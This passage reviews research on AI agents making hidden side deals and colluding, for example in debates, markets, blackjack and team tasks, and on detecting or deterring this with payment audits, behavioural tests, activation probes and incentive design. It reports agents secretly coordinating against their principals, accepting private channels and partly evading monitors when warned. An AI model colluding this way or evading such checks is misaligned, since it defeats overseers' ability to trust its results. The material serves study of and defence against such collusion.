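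Role-play is harder to rule out. Liar's Bar is a game about deceiving people, and a player might reasonably treat a secret ally offered by the game's designer as part of the game. Zeng and Rudzicz tested this by having the player find the tool on its own, with no offer from the designer. Most models accepted the channel about as often as before, though GPT-4.1's acceptance rate fell to 52%. But the player still knew it was in a game. Cobben and colleagues' results, described earlier, suggest that this matters, since models cooperated far more in stories about AI risks than when they saw only the payoffs.

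In response to the complaint that these markets are artificial, *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* argues that stable competitors and predictable demand make collusion easier in real markets than in simple simulations. It also points out that nobody knows the true demand in a real market, so nobody can measure exactly how far prices exceed the competitive level. Both points are fair, but real markets may also have more sellers and a mixture of pricing methods, which kept prices down in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Some evidence comes from Colosseum, a less game-like set of workplace tasks cited in *Sticky Collusion*, where agents with a private channel formed coalitions at their team's expense.

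Many of the models were weak or are now out of date, but better models would not necessarily collude less. GPT-5.4 obeyed an instruction not to collude, while the same instruction confused a small model. But among the prompted pricing models, only GPT-5.2 punished cheating, which takes more skill than charging a high price. The newer models in Zeng and Rudzicz's study accepted most of the neutrally worded offers when nobody mentioned an evaluator, and the models in CoopEval could write contracts that made cooperation worthwhile.

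## How can a hidden side deal be detected?

A side bet can leave traces in the agents' accounts, their play and the models' internal activity. No published study seems to have tested whether any of these traces exposes a side bet between opponents. The experiments below concern collusion without payment, except one in which agents bet money against a casino.

### Payments that follow results

If the winner of every contest pays the loser 5, an auditor who has both agents' accounts and a list of results can see that the money always flows from winner to loser. Two honest agents might also pay each other, for data or computing time, but the direction of those payments should have nothing to do with who won. If each direction is equally likely, the chance that ten payments all go from winner to loser is 1 in 1,024. Ten such payments are therefore strong evidence against a particular pair, although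 an auditor who checks 1,000 honest pairs should expect about one to show the same pattern by chance.

Agents can make the pattern harder to detect by settling up less often. Suppose Alice and Bob compete 100 times, and the winner of each contest owes the loser 5. If Alice wins 54 and Bob wins 46, she owes him 270 and he owes her 230, so she can settle everything with a single payment of 40 that looks like any other invoice payment. They could also pay through an intermediary, or Alice could overpay Bob for a service he really provides.

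The blackjack sessions run by Rose and colleagues come closest to testing whether money records can reveal a hidden side deal. Four agents play together, and in half of the sessions two of them secretly work as a card-counting team. One tracks which cards have been dealt and hints at the count in its small talk. The other bets more when the remaining cards favour the players. Over 20 sessions, the correlation between the second agent's bets and the hidden count averaged 0.42, while for every other group of players it was within 0.04 of zero.

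A single session, which lasted only eight hands, was much less informative. The correlation ranged from −0.88 to 0.95 and was above 0.5 in only 11 of the 20 sessions, although Rose and colleagues confirmed that the agents were attempting the scheme in the other nine too. Side bets would be easier to audit in one respect, because they follow the result of the contest, which is usually public, whereas the card counters' bets followed a number that other players would have had to work out.

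Favours don't appear in any account, so a principal has to look for them in what the agents do. A debater could return a favour by losing a later debate to the same opponent, much as the sumo wrestlers returned wins at their next meeting. Agents that divide up work can return favours through the tasks they assign. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) quotes an agent that privately proposes to take one light task while its partner takes another, so that both avoid the heavier ones.

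### Playing differently against a partner

A debater that has made a deal with one opponent should argue less forcefully against that opponent than against a stranger. Suppose Alice exposes a flaw in 60% of her debates with strangers but in only 20% of her debates with Bob. With 50 debates of each kind, the gap is about four and a half standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. But a partial hedge might lower the rate only to 50%, and it would take about 200 debates of each kind for that gap to reach two standard errors.

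Bob's arguments may also have contained fewer flaws than the strangers'. With AI agents, a principal can rule out this explanation by planting a flaw in an argument and showing the same argument to two copies of Alice, once under Bob's name and once under a stranger's. Both copies must keep whatever memory holds the deal, and the argument must include any signal Alice uses to recognise Bob.

Total variation distance is a standard measure of the size of such a difference. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each action's probabilities in the two situations. In the example, the probabilities of exposing a flaw and of staying silent each differ by 0.4, so the distance is half of 0.8, or 0.4.

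*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* uses this measure to compare an agent's actions after its rival has cooperated with its actions after the rival has deviated. It proves that in a class of two-player repeated games, the distance between the two cannot fall below a certain minimum if a threat of punishment sustains the collusion. Two debaters who rely on trust and retaliation would therefore reveal themselves whenever one broke the deal. Debaters whose stakes are in escrow don't need to retaliate, so this test could miss them.

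Comparing how an agent treats suspected partners and strangers fails to reveal a side deal when the agent treats everyone alike. A debater that has hedged with an outsider will argue weakly against every opponent. Copies of one model that habitually go easy on each other may also go easy on strangers. In *Sticky Collusion*, for example, agents kept accepting a newcomer's work without verification.

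The comparison can also implicate agents that have no deal. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2006) examines a tournament in which computer programs repeatedly played the prisoner's dilemma against each other. Three entries scored worse than a program that moved at random, and they looked like accomplices entered to sacrifice their own scores for a partner's. Two of the programs that benefited, including the winner, had triggered this behaviour by accident when they followed a rule for restoring cooperation after a mistake.

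The paper concludes that collusion with such simple triggers is "essentially undetectable", because nobody can accuse a program of cheating for making moves that were sensible anyway. That conclusion is too strong when a principal can inspect the agents' memory and messages. Still, the principal needs evidence beyond the record of play, which shows who benefited but not whether there was an agreement.

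### Who gains from each move

*Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) presents a method for detecting collusion in games such as poker without assuming any particular pattern of cheating. The method builds a "collusion table" that captures how much the players' actions benefit one another. The invented figures below illustrate this with the average effect of each player's decisions, in chips per hand, compared with ordinary play.

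| | Effect on Alice | Effect on Bob | Effect on Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's decisions | −1 | +3 | −2 |
| Bob's decisions | +3 | −1 | −2 |
| Carol's decisions | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| Total | +1 | +1 | −2 |

Alice and Bob each lose a chip through their own decisions but gain three through the other's. If Alice were a poor player, her mistakes would tend to help Bob and Carol alike. Here they help Bob and hurt Carol, while Bob's help Alice and also hurt Carol.

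A debate between Alice and Bob has no third player like Carol. Whatever Alice gives up goes to Bob, so the table would look the same whether she was holding back or was just not very good. To tell the difference, the principal would need to know how well she argues against other opponents, which again means comparing how agents perform against partners and against strangers.

Somebody also has to estimate the effect of each move. In a debate, one could ask several judges to estimate Alice's chance of winning before and after each speech. But if Bob keeps quiet about a flaw that the judges haven't noticed, their estimates don't change, and the table shows no loss to him from his silence. Planted flaws would help with this too, because the principal would know what Bob had left out.

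Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, look for coordination between moves instead of benefits. They use mutual information, which measures how much one player's action reveals about another's:

*I* = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))].

Here *p*(*x*, *y*) is how often the two players choose *x* and *y* together, and *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are how often each choice occurs overall. In rock paper scissors, two players who choose independently have mutual information of zero. If they always make the same move, and choose each move a third of the time, their mutual information is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If they coordinate this way in half the rounds and choose independently in the rest, it drops to 0.33 bits. Bonjour and colleagues report that the measure detected varying levels of collusion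 in repeated rock paper scissors and also worked in poker.

A side bet may not create any mutual information between the players' actions. Two players who have agreed to split the prize can each move at random, and the mutual information between their moves will be zero. Honest debaters constantly respond to each other, so their mutual information is high. The measure is therefore better suited to finding partners who coordinate against a third player than to finding opponents who have both stopped trying.

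### Planning in words and colluding in deeds

Nakamura and colleagues audit teams of agents that are supposed to cooperate. In one task, the agents divide a list of software jobs. Each agent knows only its own skills and costs, and may claim one job. Claiming a job that another agent has taken lowers the team's score. Because the scoring rule is explicit, a computer can find the best division of the work.

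The team's regret is the gap between the best joint score and the team's actual score. An agent's own regret is how much more it could have earned by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. Nakamura and colleagues calculate a "coalition advantage" by subtracting the average regret of the suspected colluders from the average regret of everyone else. If two colluders each have a regret of 1 point and the other agents each have a regret of 4, the coalition advantage is 3.

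Nakamura and colleagues measure talk separately, using GPT-5.4 to read the agents' messages and rate the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. On 36 transcripts that three people had also rated, its ratings agreed with the human consensus about as well as an individual person's did. Together, the two measures distinguish agents that plan collusion and carry it out from agents that only talk about it, which the researchers call "collusion on paper", and from agents that gain an advantage without saying anything suspicious.

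To test what agents would do without encouragement, two randomly chosen members of each team received a private channel with no suggested use. Across 19 models, the average rating for collusive talk rose by 0.51 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.71. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so there may have been no effect. The advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, about what chance would produce. The private coalitions mentioned in the previous section therefore show up much more clearly in what the agents wrote than in what they did.

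GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. In 50 runs with and without the channel, its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval of 0.07 to 4.30. But Nakamura and colleagues chose this model for the larger test because it had already shown a big increase, so the result is only suggestive.

The agents were better at colluding when told to maximise their joint reward. Coalition advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the rating for collusive talk rose by at least one point, also in 15. But higher ratings for talk were not associated with a larger advantage. A monitor that checks messages would flag many plans that never succeeded, and one that checks only actions would miss failed attempts.

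A principal who looks only at the team's overall performance may not notice a side deal. In a hospital task, some coalitions that included the agent controlling supplies had instructions to benefit themselves without hurting the overall result. Their teams performed about as well as honest teams, but the coalitions usually did better than the other agents.

An audit works well when a principal can read the private channel. Nakamura and colleagues had a model check the private messages of agents told to collude, then post any coordination it found on the public message board. Average coalition advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. This is evidence about known channels, and two debaters could arrange a bet through one the principal doesn't know about.

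These measures need some changes to fit a contest between two opponents. Coalition advantage has no meaning if both players belong to the coalition, and the method assumes the auditor already knows who the members are. Regret is still useful. On questions whose answers the principal knows, one could compare the judge's accuracy after debates between a suspected pair and after debates between an honest pair.

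### Probes inside the models

Agents that say nothing about a deal may still have to keep track of it internally. An activation probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect some property of the model's behavior. Rose and colleagues created the benchmark NARCBench to test whether such probes can detect collusion in a group of agents.

In the training data, a committee of four agents chooses between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. In the collusive runs, two of the agents receive secret instructions to push for the worse option and agree privately on how to do it. Rose and colleagues discarded runs in which these two did not coordinate or did not both vote as instructed, which left 36 of 50. They trained a probe to tell the colluders' internal activity from that of the honest members.

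The probe gives each agent a score, and the next step is to turn four scores into a verdict on the group. Rose and colleagues tried five methods:

- Take the highest score, in case one colluder stands out.
- Subtract the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, in case the colluders form a separate group.
- Train a second classifier on the spread, range and average of the scores, together with the difference in the previous method.
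- Sort the agents by score and train a classifier on their full internal activity.
- Ignore the scores and measure how similar the agents' internal activity is.

For example, if the scores are 2.1, 1.8, 0.2 and −0.1, the highest score is 2.1, and the difference between the average of the top two and the average of the bottom two is 1.95 − 0.05 = 1.9. No statistical method is known to be best in every case. The highest score works well if one agent reveals the group, while the difference between pairs suits a group known to contain exactly two colluders.

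Rose and colleagues tested the trained probes on new committee cases, six other kinds of task and the blackjack sessions. The six other kinds included tasks such as getting a security flaw past code reviewers or promoting a particular stock. The table gives the AUROC of the best method for each model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

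| Model | Committees, as in training | Other tasks | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the probes would work in practice, because a principal would not know in advance which method would work best. Measuring similarity scored 0.99 at blackjack with gpt-oss but only 0.48 on the other tasks with Qwen. Accuracy also fell in larger groups. With eight Qwen agents, two of them colluding, the best method reached 0.64 on the other tasks.

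A detector with a high AUROC can also miss many collusive runs when false alarms must be rare. With false alarms limited to 1% of honest runs, the best method for Llama caught 38% of the collusive runs in tasks other than blackjack. At blackjack, one method caught all of them.

As a baseline, Rose and colleagues had language models look for collusion in the blackjack conversations. Qwen3-32B caught 1 of 20 collusive sessions, and 3 when told to look for card counting. Claude Sonnet 5 at first flagged every session, honest or not. When told about card counting, it caught 19 of the collusive sessions but also flagged 9 of the 20 honest ones. With examples of card counting, it made no mistakes. With examples from the committees, which the probes had also learned from, it caught 11 collusive sessions and raised no false alarms. A text monitor can therefore do very well if the principal already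 knows the scheme, while the probes did well without having seen it.

### Detecting the instruction or the decision

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, argue that such results make probes look better than they are. They built a larger benchmark of 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews and identified three pitfalls.

A test can overstate how well a detector works if the outcome of the vote reveals which runs were collusive. If the test includes only collusive runs in which every colluder voted for the chosen option, a rule that just looks for votes for that option reaches an AUROC of 0.99. Before the vote, the same rule detects nothing. Models that read the discussion drop from 0.97 after the vote to 0.67 before it. Mohsin and Rahman therefore score every attempt at collusion before the vote, whether or not it succeeds.

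The most damaging pitfall is that a probe may detect the instruction to collude instead of collusion itself. In NARCBench's training data, every colluder had received such an instruction and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction plus a sentence saying they had decided not to take part, and these agents refused in the private channel. A probe trained the NARCBench way could not tell the colluders from the refusers (AUROC 0.46). In their reconstruction, a second published detector, which flags agents whose internal activity differs from normal, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

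The remaining pitfall is concluding too much from a comparison with monitors that read text. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. Mohsin and Rahman built a classifier that was given the option each agent supported in every round, and it caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Text monitors miss these attempts mostly because the public discussion contains little evidence.

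They then trained two better probes. The first learned to tell colluders from a wide range of innocent agents, including the refusers. For the second, they gave every agent the same invitation to collude and trained the probe to tell those that joined from those that refused. Since every agent had seen it, this probe could not use the invitation's presence to identify colluders.

| Test | Probe trained with refusers | Probe trained on free choices |
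|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers (AUROC) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction deleted (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Attempts caught before the vote, at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |
| Goal trained into the model, no instruction (AUROC) | 0.995 | 0.93 |

Mohsin and Rahman produced the second row by feeding the agents' messages through the model again without the instruction. The first probe did little better than guessing, so it had relied mostly on the instruction. It also flagged 59% of the runs in which agents had the instruction but never acted on it. The second probe kept more of its accuracy, which suggests that the agents' decisions leave some trace. It is still a weak alarm, and it made its worst mistakes on agents that coordinated privately for honest reasons.

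The last row comes from a test with no collusion prompt. Mohsin and Rahman trained one version of the model on colluders' replies, with the instructions removed, and another on replies from honest agents that had also coordinated. All the agents then received the same honest prompt. Those trained on colluders' replies voted for the worse option 96% of the time, and the others never did. Both probes separated the two versions well, even on messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the worse option.

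The probes ranked the runs well, but their alarm thresholds no longer worked. At the threshold that had earlier given 1% false alarms, the first probe flagged every collusive run but also 21% of the runs with the honestly trained version. The second raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive runs. The test covered ten committee cases and one trained version of the model, and the probes may have responded to traces of the colluders' writing style. Still, it shows that a probe can detect something even when the model has not been instructed to collude.

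Probes do worse when nobody instructs or trains the agents to collude. Both teams tried their probes on the code-checking task by Shi, Zhang and Yang described earlier, in which agents accept work that they cannot verify. In Rose and colleagues' version, the best of five methods scored 0.73 and three did no better than guessing. Mohsin and Rahman's probe scored 0.50, while a simple word-counting classifier scored 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly.

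Rose and colleagues, by contrast, found that the agents spelled out the collusion in only 2 of 229 episodes. The difference may be because they generated their own episodes and searched the agents' verdict explanations and later reflections. They acknowledge that some of these agents may just have shown poor judgement.

A side bet would pose further problems for probes. If Bob offers Alice a bet and she refuses, the offer stays in her record of the conversation, and a probe like NARCBench's might flag her for having received it. If she accepts, she may not resemble the colluders that the probe was trained on. Those colluders were pushing a group towards a bad decision, whereas a debater that has split the prize may stop looking for errors, and the benchmarks contain no examples of that behaviour.

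Agents may also try to avoid detection. When Mohsin and Rahman warned the agents about a monitor, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 71%, and it fell to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the threshold recovered much of this loss. These agents were only told to evade the probe, and agents trained to do so might evade it more often.

Finally, a probe needs access to the internal activity of every agent it monitors. A developer that runs both sides of a debate has that access, but the customer in an auction between two companies' agents usually does not.

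### How often an alarm is right

Even an accurate test gives mostly false alarms if side deals are rare. Suppose 1% of matches are fixed, and a test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. In 10,000 matches, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct. A principal who penalised the agents after every alarm would punish more than five honest pairs for every guilty one. The test is still useful for choosing which matches to examine more closely, since it narrows 10,000 matches to 585 and keeps most of the fixed ones.

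Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than catching the last few cheats. If the test caught every fixed match but still flagged 5% of honest ones, 17% of its alarms would be correct. If it caught 90% of fixed matches and flagged only 1% of honest ones, 48% of its alarms would be correct. The best NARCBench method for Llama on new kinds of task caught 38% of collusive runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. At those rates, it would produce 38 correct alarms and 99 false ones, so about 28% would be correct.

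Repeated contests give the principal more evidence. Suppose that 1% of pairs fix all their matches and the rest fix none. An alarm is 18 times as likely for a guilty pair as for an honest one, since the probabilities are 90% and 5%. The odds of guilt start at 1 to 99. They rise to 18 to 99 after one alarm and to 324 to 99 after two in a row, a probability of 77%. After three, the probability is 98%.

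This calculation assumes that false alarms in different matches are independent. But an honest pair's style may set off the test every time. A second alarm from a different kind of evidence, such as the agents' accounts, is therefore stronger evidence of a side deal than a second alarm from the same test.

A principal who checks after every match also has more chances to raise a false alarm. Rose and colleagues describe a way to limit this risk, though they have not yet tried it on agents. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and, after each round, multiplies it by a number that measures the new evidence of a side deal. If the agents are honest, that number averages at most 1, so the score does not tend to grow. If the monitor raises an alarm only when the score reaches 100, the chance of ever accusing an honest group is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues.

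The 90% and 5% in the example are invented, and nobody knows the real figures for side bets. To measure them, researchers could offer debaters a binding bet before a random half of their matches and see which tests pick out the matches in which both accepted. The debaters that turned the offer down would be the most useful comparison, because a good test should not flag them.

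## Can a contest be designed so that side deals do not pay?

A principal that cannot reliably detect side bets can try to make them unprofitable. Chen's *Divide and Conquer* (2005) shows that a larger prize does not do this. In Chen's model, two agents each either work or coast. The principal can see who did better but could not prove in court how good either result was, so it can only promise a prize to whoever did better.

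Suppose two agents compete for a prize, and each produces a good result 80% of the time if it works and 40% if it coasts. Working costs 1, and a coin toss settles ties. Working raises an agent's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, so a prize of 5 is just enough to make both agents work. With a prize of 10, each nets 4 on average if there is no side deal. But if they agree beforehand that the winner will give the loser half the prize, both can coast and get 5. The deal saves each agent 1 however large the prize is.

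Ishiguro (2004) looked for contracts that leave such agents nothing to gain from a side deal in *Collusion and discrimination in organizations*. By Chen's account, Ishiguro proved that no such contract gets both agents to work. The best one treats identical agents differently, rewarding one for good results and giving the other no reason to try. Since the idle agent earns the same whatever happens, the pair gains nothing by having the other agent act against its own interest. In a debate run this way, one debater would have no reason to answer the other.

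Ishiguro assumes that side payments can depend on results but not on effort, and Chen's main model does the same. Both theories therefore cover side bets but not payments for particular actions.

### Favouring one agent in secret

Chen asks whether unequal treatment could get both agents to work. Suppose the principal picks a favourite at random, announces the choice, and lets the favourite win 70% of the ties in which both agents do well. With a prize of 10 and both agents working, the favourite can expect 6.28 and the other agent 3.72. They can still collude by agreeing that the favourite will pay the other agent 3.72 if it wins, and the other agent will pay the favourite 6.28 if it wins. Each then receives the amount it could expect from working, whoever wins, so both can coast.

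The deal is harder to arrange if the principal tells only Alice who the favourite is. When she is not the favourite, she gains by claiming to be, because she would get 6.28 instead of 3.72. A side contract can discourage the lie by paying a self-declared favourite much more for winning than for losing, since a real favourite wins more often, but the larger reward for winning gives her a reason to work again.

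Chen proves that if the prize is large enough, both agents work whenever Alice is the favourite, but they still coast when she is not. If the principal makes her the favourite three quarters of the time, the pair's expected saving falls from 2 to 0.5. Moving that fraction closer to 1 requires an ever larger prize.

Chen assumes that the agents are risk-neutral, can enforce side contracts at no cost and cannot pay out more than the prize. Whoever draws up the side contract must also be unable to check Alice's claim. People can rarely prove what they were told in private, but an AI agent might show its partner the principal's message or let the partner inspect its memory. The principal also has to decide some close contests by favouritism, which is a drawback when the contest is meant to find out who is right.

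### Pay by rank, by individual standard or by joint result

A fixed prize is vulnerable to side deals because the principal pays it no matter how little the agents do. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) reviews the theory of bonuses that depend on success. An agent can earn a bonus for succeeding where the other fails, for meeting an individual standard, or for a joint success.

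Their formulas give the figures in the table below, which show what the principal expects to pay each agent to make both work. Each agent succeeds 60% of the time if it works and 20% if it coasts. Working costs an agent 1, and each agent's luck is independent of the other's.

| What earns the bonus | Cost per agent without side deals | Cost per agent with side deals |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeding when the other fails | 1.50 | at least 3.00 |
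| Own success | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Both succeeding | 1.50 | 1.13 |

Under pay by rank, two agents that share their bonuses can both coast. The principal must double the bonus from 6.25 to 12.5 to make that unattractive, but this does not prevent a deal in which only one of them coasts. Exactly one agent succeeds 48% of the time if both work, but 56% of the time if only Alice does, so the pair collects more bonuses when Bob coasts. Suppose Alice pays Bob 5 whenever she alone succeeds, and Bob gives her his whole bonus whenever he alone succeeds. She then nets 3.6 and he nets 2.4, compared with 2 each in an honest contest. This fits Ishiguro's finding that collusion leaves only one agent working.

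Joint pay costs less if the agents can observe each other's effort and make agreements about it. Each agent's effort also helps its partner earn a bonus. An agent deciding alone ignores that benefit, but a pair deciding together counts both bonuses, so a smaller bonus is enough to motivate them.

Pay by rank has the advantage of cancelling out luck that affects both agents. If shared luck makes it 5 percentage points less likely that Alice succeeds and Bob fails, and equally less likely that Bob succeeds and Alice fails, pay by rank costs only 1.19 per agent without side deals, while pay for individual success still costs 1.50. But once the agents can agree to coast together, pay by rank costs at least 2.38.

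A principal could apply this to debate by paying debaters to expose flaws as well as to win. In the earlier example, exposing a flaw cost a debater 0.1. If the principal pays 0.15 for every genuine flaw exposed, two debaters lose money by staying silent, even if they split everything. But Alice could then put errors in her own case for Bob to find and share the bonus with him. Charging her 0.15 for each error would stop this, but the pair would then gain nothing from exposing a genuine flaw and would again profit from staying silent. The principal can avoid both problems by paying only for flaws that it planted itself.

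Rewarding both debaters when the judge is right requires questions with known answers. A principal could mix these questions randomly among the others and base the joint reward on them alone, as long as the debaters cannot tell them apart from the rest.

### When agents should be allowed to share risk

Some side deals benefit the principal. Itoh (1991), in *Cooperation in Hierarchical Organizations*, considers two risk-averse agents whose pay rises with measured output. If they cannot observe each other's effort, the principal never gains from letting them trade risk. The agents would insure each other and then work less, and the principal could have offered any useful insurance itself.

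The answer can change if the agents observe each other's effort perfectly and can make binding agreements about it. Suppose each agent receives 60% of the value of its own output. The principal can instead give each agent 30% of both outputs. An agent acting alone would now work less, but the pair still receives 60% of each output, so they agree to work as hard as before. If luck on the two tasks is independent, the variance of each agent's pay falls by half, because the shares are smaller and good luck on one task can offset bad luck on the other. Since the agents bear less risk, they will accept lower average pay.

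Itoh also reports that, in Holmström and Milgrom's *Regulating trade among agents* (1990), the principal gains from such trades only if the correlation between the agents' luck is below a certain level. Above that level, comparing the agents with each other removes more risk than trading could, and trading would undo the comparison.

Two agents repairing separate pieces of software could meet these conditions if each had full access to the other's work log. Debaters do not meet them, because a debater's effort lowers its opponent's chance of winning, and Itoh's result requires that one agent's effort leave the other's output unchanged. The benefit would also be small for models that are close to risk-neutral, as most models in the lottery experiments were.

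### Limits on betting and insurance

A principal can ban contestants from betting on the contest, as prediction markets now do with people who can influence an event. But such a ban is hard to enforce against agents that bet with each other in private.

Insurance law has a narrower rule that the buyer must have an insurable interest, meaning that the insured event would cause the buyer a loss. Britain's Life Assurance Act 1774 imposed this requirement on life insurance and limited the payout to the value of the buyer's interest. Without such a rule, someone could insure a stranger's life and profit from the death.

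In a contest, the rule would stop a match-fixer from betting against a team it has bribed, because the fixer loses nothing when that team is beaten. It would also stop a contestant from buying 12 tickets against itself when the prize is 10. But a contestant loses 10 by being beaten, so it could still buy 10 tickets and be equally well off whether it wins or loses. A principal that wants effort therefore needs a lower limit. If contestants may insure only 2 of the 10, winning is still worth 8 more than losing.

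Forecasting needs a different remedy, because an agent rewarded for accuracy may cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose an agent forecasts whether its own project will succeed and receives a reward of 1 minus the squared error of its forecast, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. If the true chance of success is 70%, an honest forecast earns 0.79 on average, while an agent that sabotages the project and predicts certain failure earns 1.

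The principal can fix this by adding a bonus of 1 whenever the project succeeds. The bonus does not depend on the forecast, so honesty is still the best policy. An honest agent that gives the project a chance *p* of success now expects

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) + *p* = 1 + *p*².

The agent's expected pay increases with *p*, the probability of success, so any action that makes success less likely lowers it. At 70%, the agent expects 1.49, while sabotage still earns 1. The principal pays more than before and has to know in advance which outcome it wants. The agent must also have no outside bet on failure large enough to outweigh the bonus.

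### Rewarding the first to report

Competition authorities break up cartels by offering leniency to the first member that confesses. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* describes a cartel of truck makers that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. One member, MAN, had revealed the cartel and so avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

The same idea could work against a side bet. In the earlier contest for a prize of 10, each agent nets 3 if both compete honestly and 5 if they split the prize and coast. Suppose the principal pays 3 to the first agent that reports a bet before the contest, fines the other agent 4 and cancels the bet. The agent that reports gets the reward of 3 plus 3 from competing honestly, which is more than the 5 it would get by keeping the deal. The fine has to exceed the reward, or two agents could make bets just to report them and share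 the proceeds.

The agents can discourage reporting by adding a clause to the bet under which each deposits 5 and a reporter forfeits its deposit to the other. Reporting then leaves an agent with only 1, so the reward would have to exceed 7 to make reporting worthwhile, unless the principal can seize the deposits. Copies of one model that always make the same choice pose another difficulty. If one tries to report, so does the other, and each has an even chance of being first. Each would then end with 2.5 on average, so copies that foresee this will stay silent.

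*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* argues that leniency should be particularly effective against tacit collusion, because each agent has to worry that the other will report it. This seems doubtful, because an agent in a tacit pact has little evidence to hand over, and the principal could not easily tell a true report from an invented one. An agent reporting a side bet can prove it by handing over the contract.

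### Taking away money, partners and memory

A developer controls its agents' surroundings far more closely than an employer controls its workers'. It can give agents budgets they cannot transfer, such as credits that only approved suppliers accept. This rules out most one-off bets, though agents can still settle bets with favours. It also stops them from buying data or help from one another. The Economy of Minds agents, for example, did worse at financial research without the auctions in which they paid one another.

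The developer could also let unused budgets expire, so that agents save nothing by making less effort. But the agents would then have no reason to economise, and might spend money on searches that help nobody.

Changing opponents weakens side deals that depend on future dealings. Suppose that after each contest there is a 90% chance of another, so an agent can expect nine more. If it always faces the same opponent, and the bet is worth 2 to it each time, the future deals are worth 18, so a winner that owes 5 will pay. If the principal picks each opponent at random from four, the agent expects to meet this one only 2.25 more times. The future deals are then worth 4.5, which is less than the 5 owed, so the winner keeps the money. A smaller bet, in which the winner owes 1 and each agent gains 0.72 per contest, survives with up to six possible opponents.

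This calculation assumes that opponents do not share information about who has cheated. If they do, or if they are copies with a common memory, changing partners achieves little. It can also lower performance when some agents are better suited to a task or to each other.

Clearing memory between contests prevents agents from rewarding loyalty or punishing a cheat, but also erases what they have learned about the work. Deleting only part of the memory preserves more of that knowledge but, as the code-checking experiments showed, may also preserve the collusion. Neither changing partners nor clearing memory stops agents from colluding through escrow.

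A principal can also hide the result from the agents. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* notes that officials often prefer sealed bids because a cartel member can break its promise without the others noticing immediately. Debaters that never learn the verdict cannot settle a bet on it, unless an escrow service can get the verdict from someone else. Hiding the verdict also prevents debaters from using it to learn which arguments worked.

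### Written rules and enforced penalties

A principal could tell its agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares such an instruction with enforced penalties in a simulated market. Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much to produce of each of two products. The firms could not talk to or pay each other, so the experiment concerns collusion without payment. But they saw past prices, quantities and profits, and could divide the market by each concentrating on one product.

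In one version the firms had no rules, and in another their prompts prohibited collusion and market division. In the third, a program watched the public results for signs of coordination, such as high concentration. It first issued a warning and then imposed fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it suspended firms from the market. Firms could earn credits towards lower fines by returning to competitive behaviour.

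Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each version 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings. They scored collusion from 0 to 4 by how far concentration and specialisation exceeded the levels expected from firms acting independently.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion (score of 4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
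| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The prohibition lowered the average score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. Penalties lowered the score in all six pairings.

The program punished firms for roughly the same patterns that the score measured, so the firms may have learned to avoid those patterns without competing harder in other ways. Their lower profits do not prove that they competed harder, because the fines account for part of the drop. The firms under penalties also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover, while the written prohibition never changed. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better information.

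The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the threat of penalties alone did not make firms comply. Enforcement consisted mostly of mild penalties, with 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions.

### How likely detection has to be

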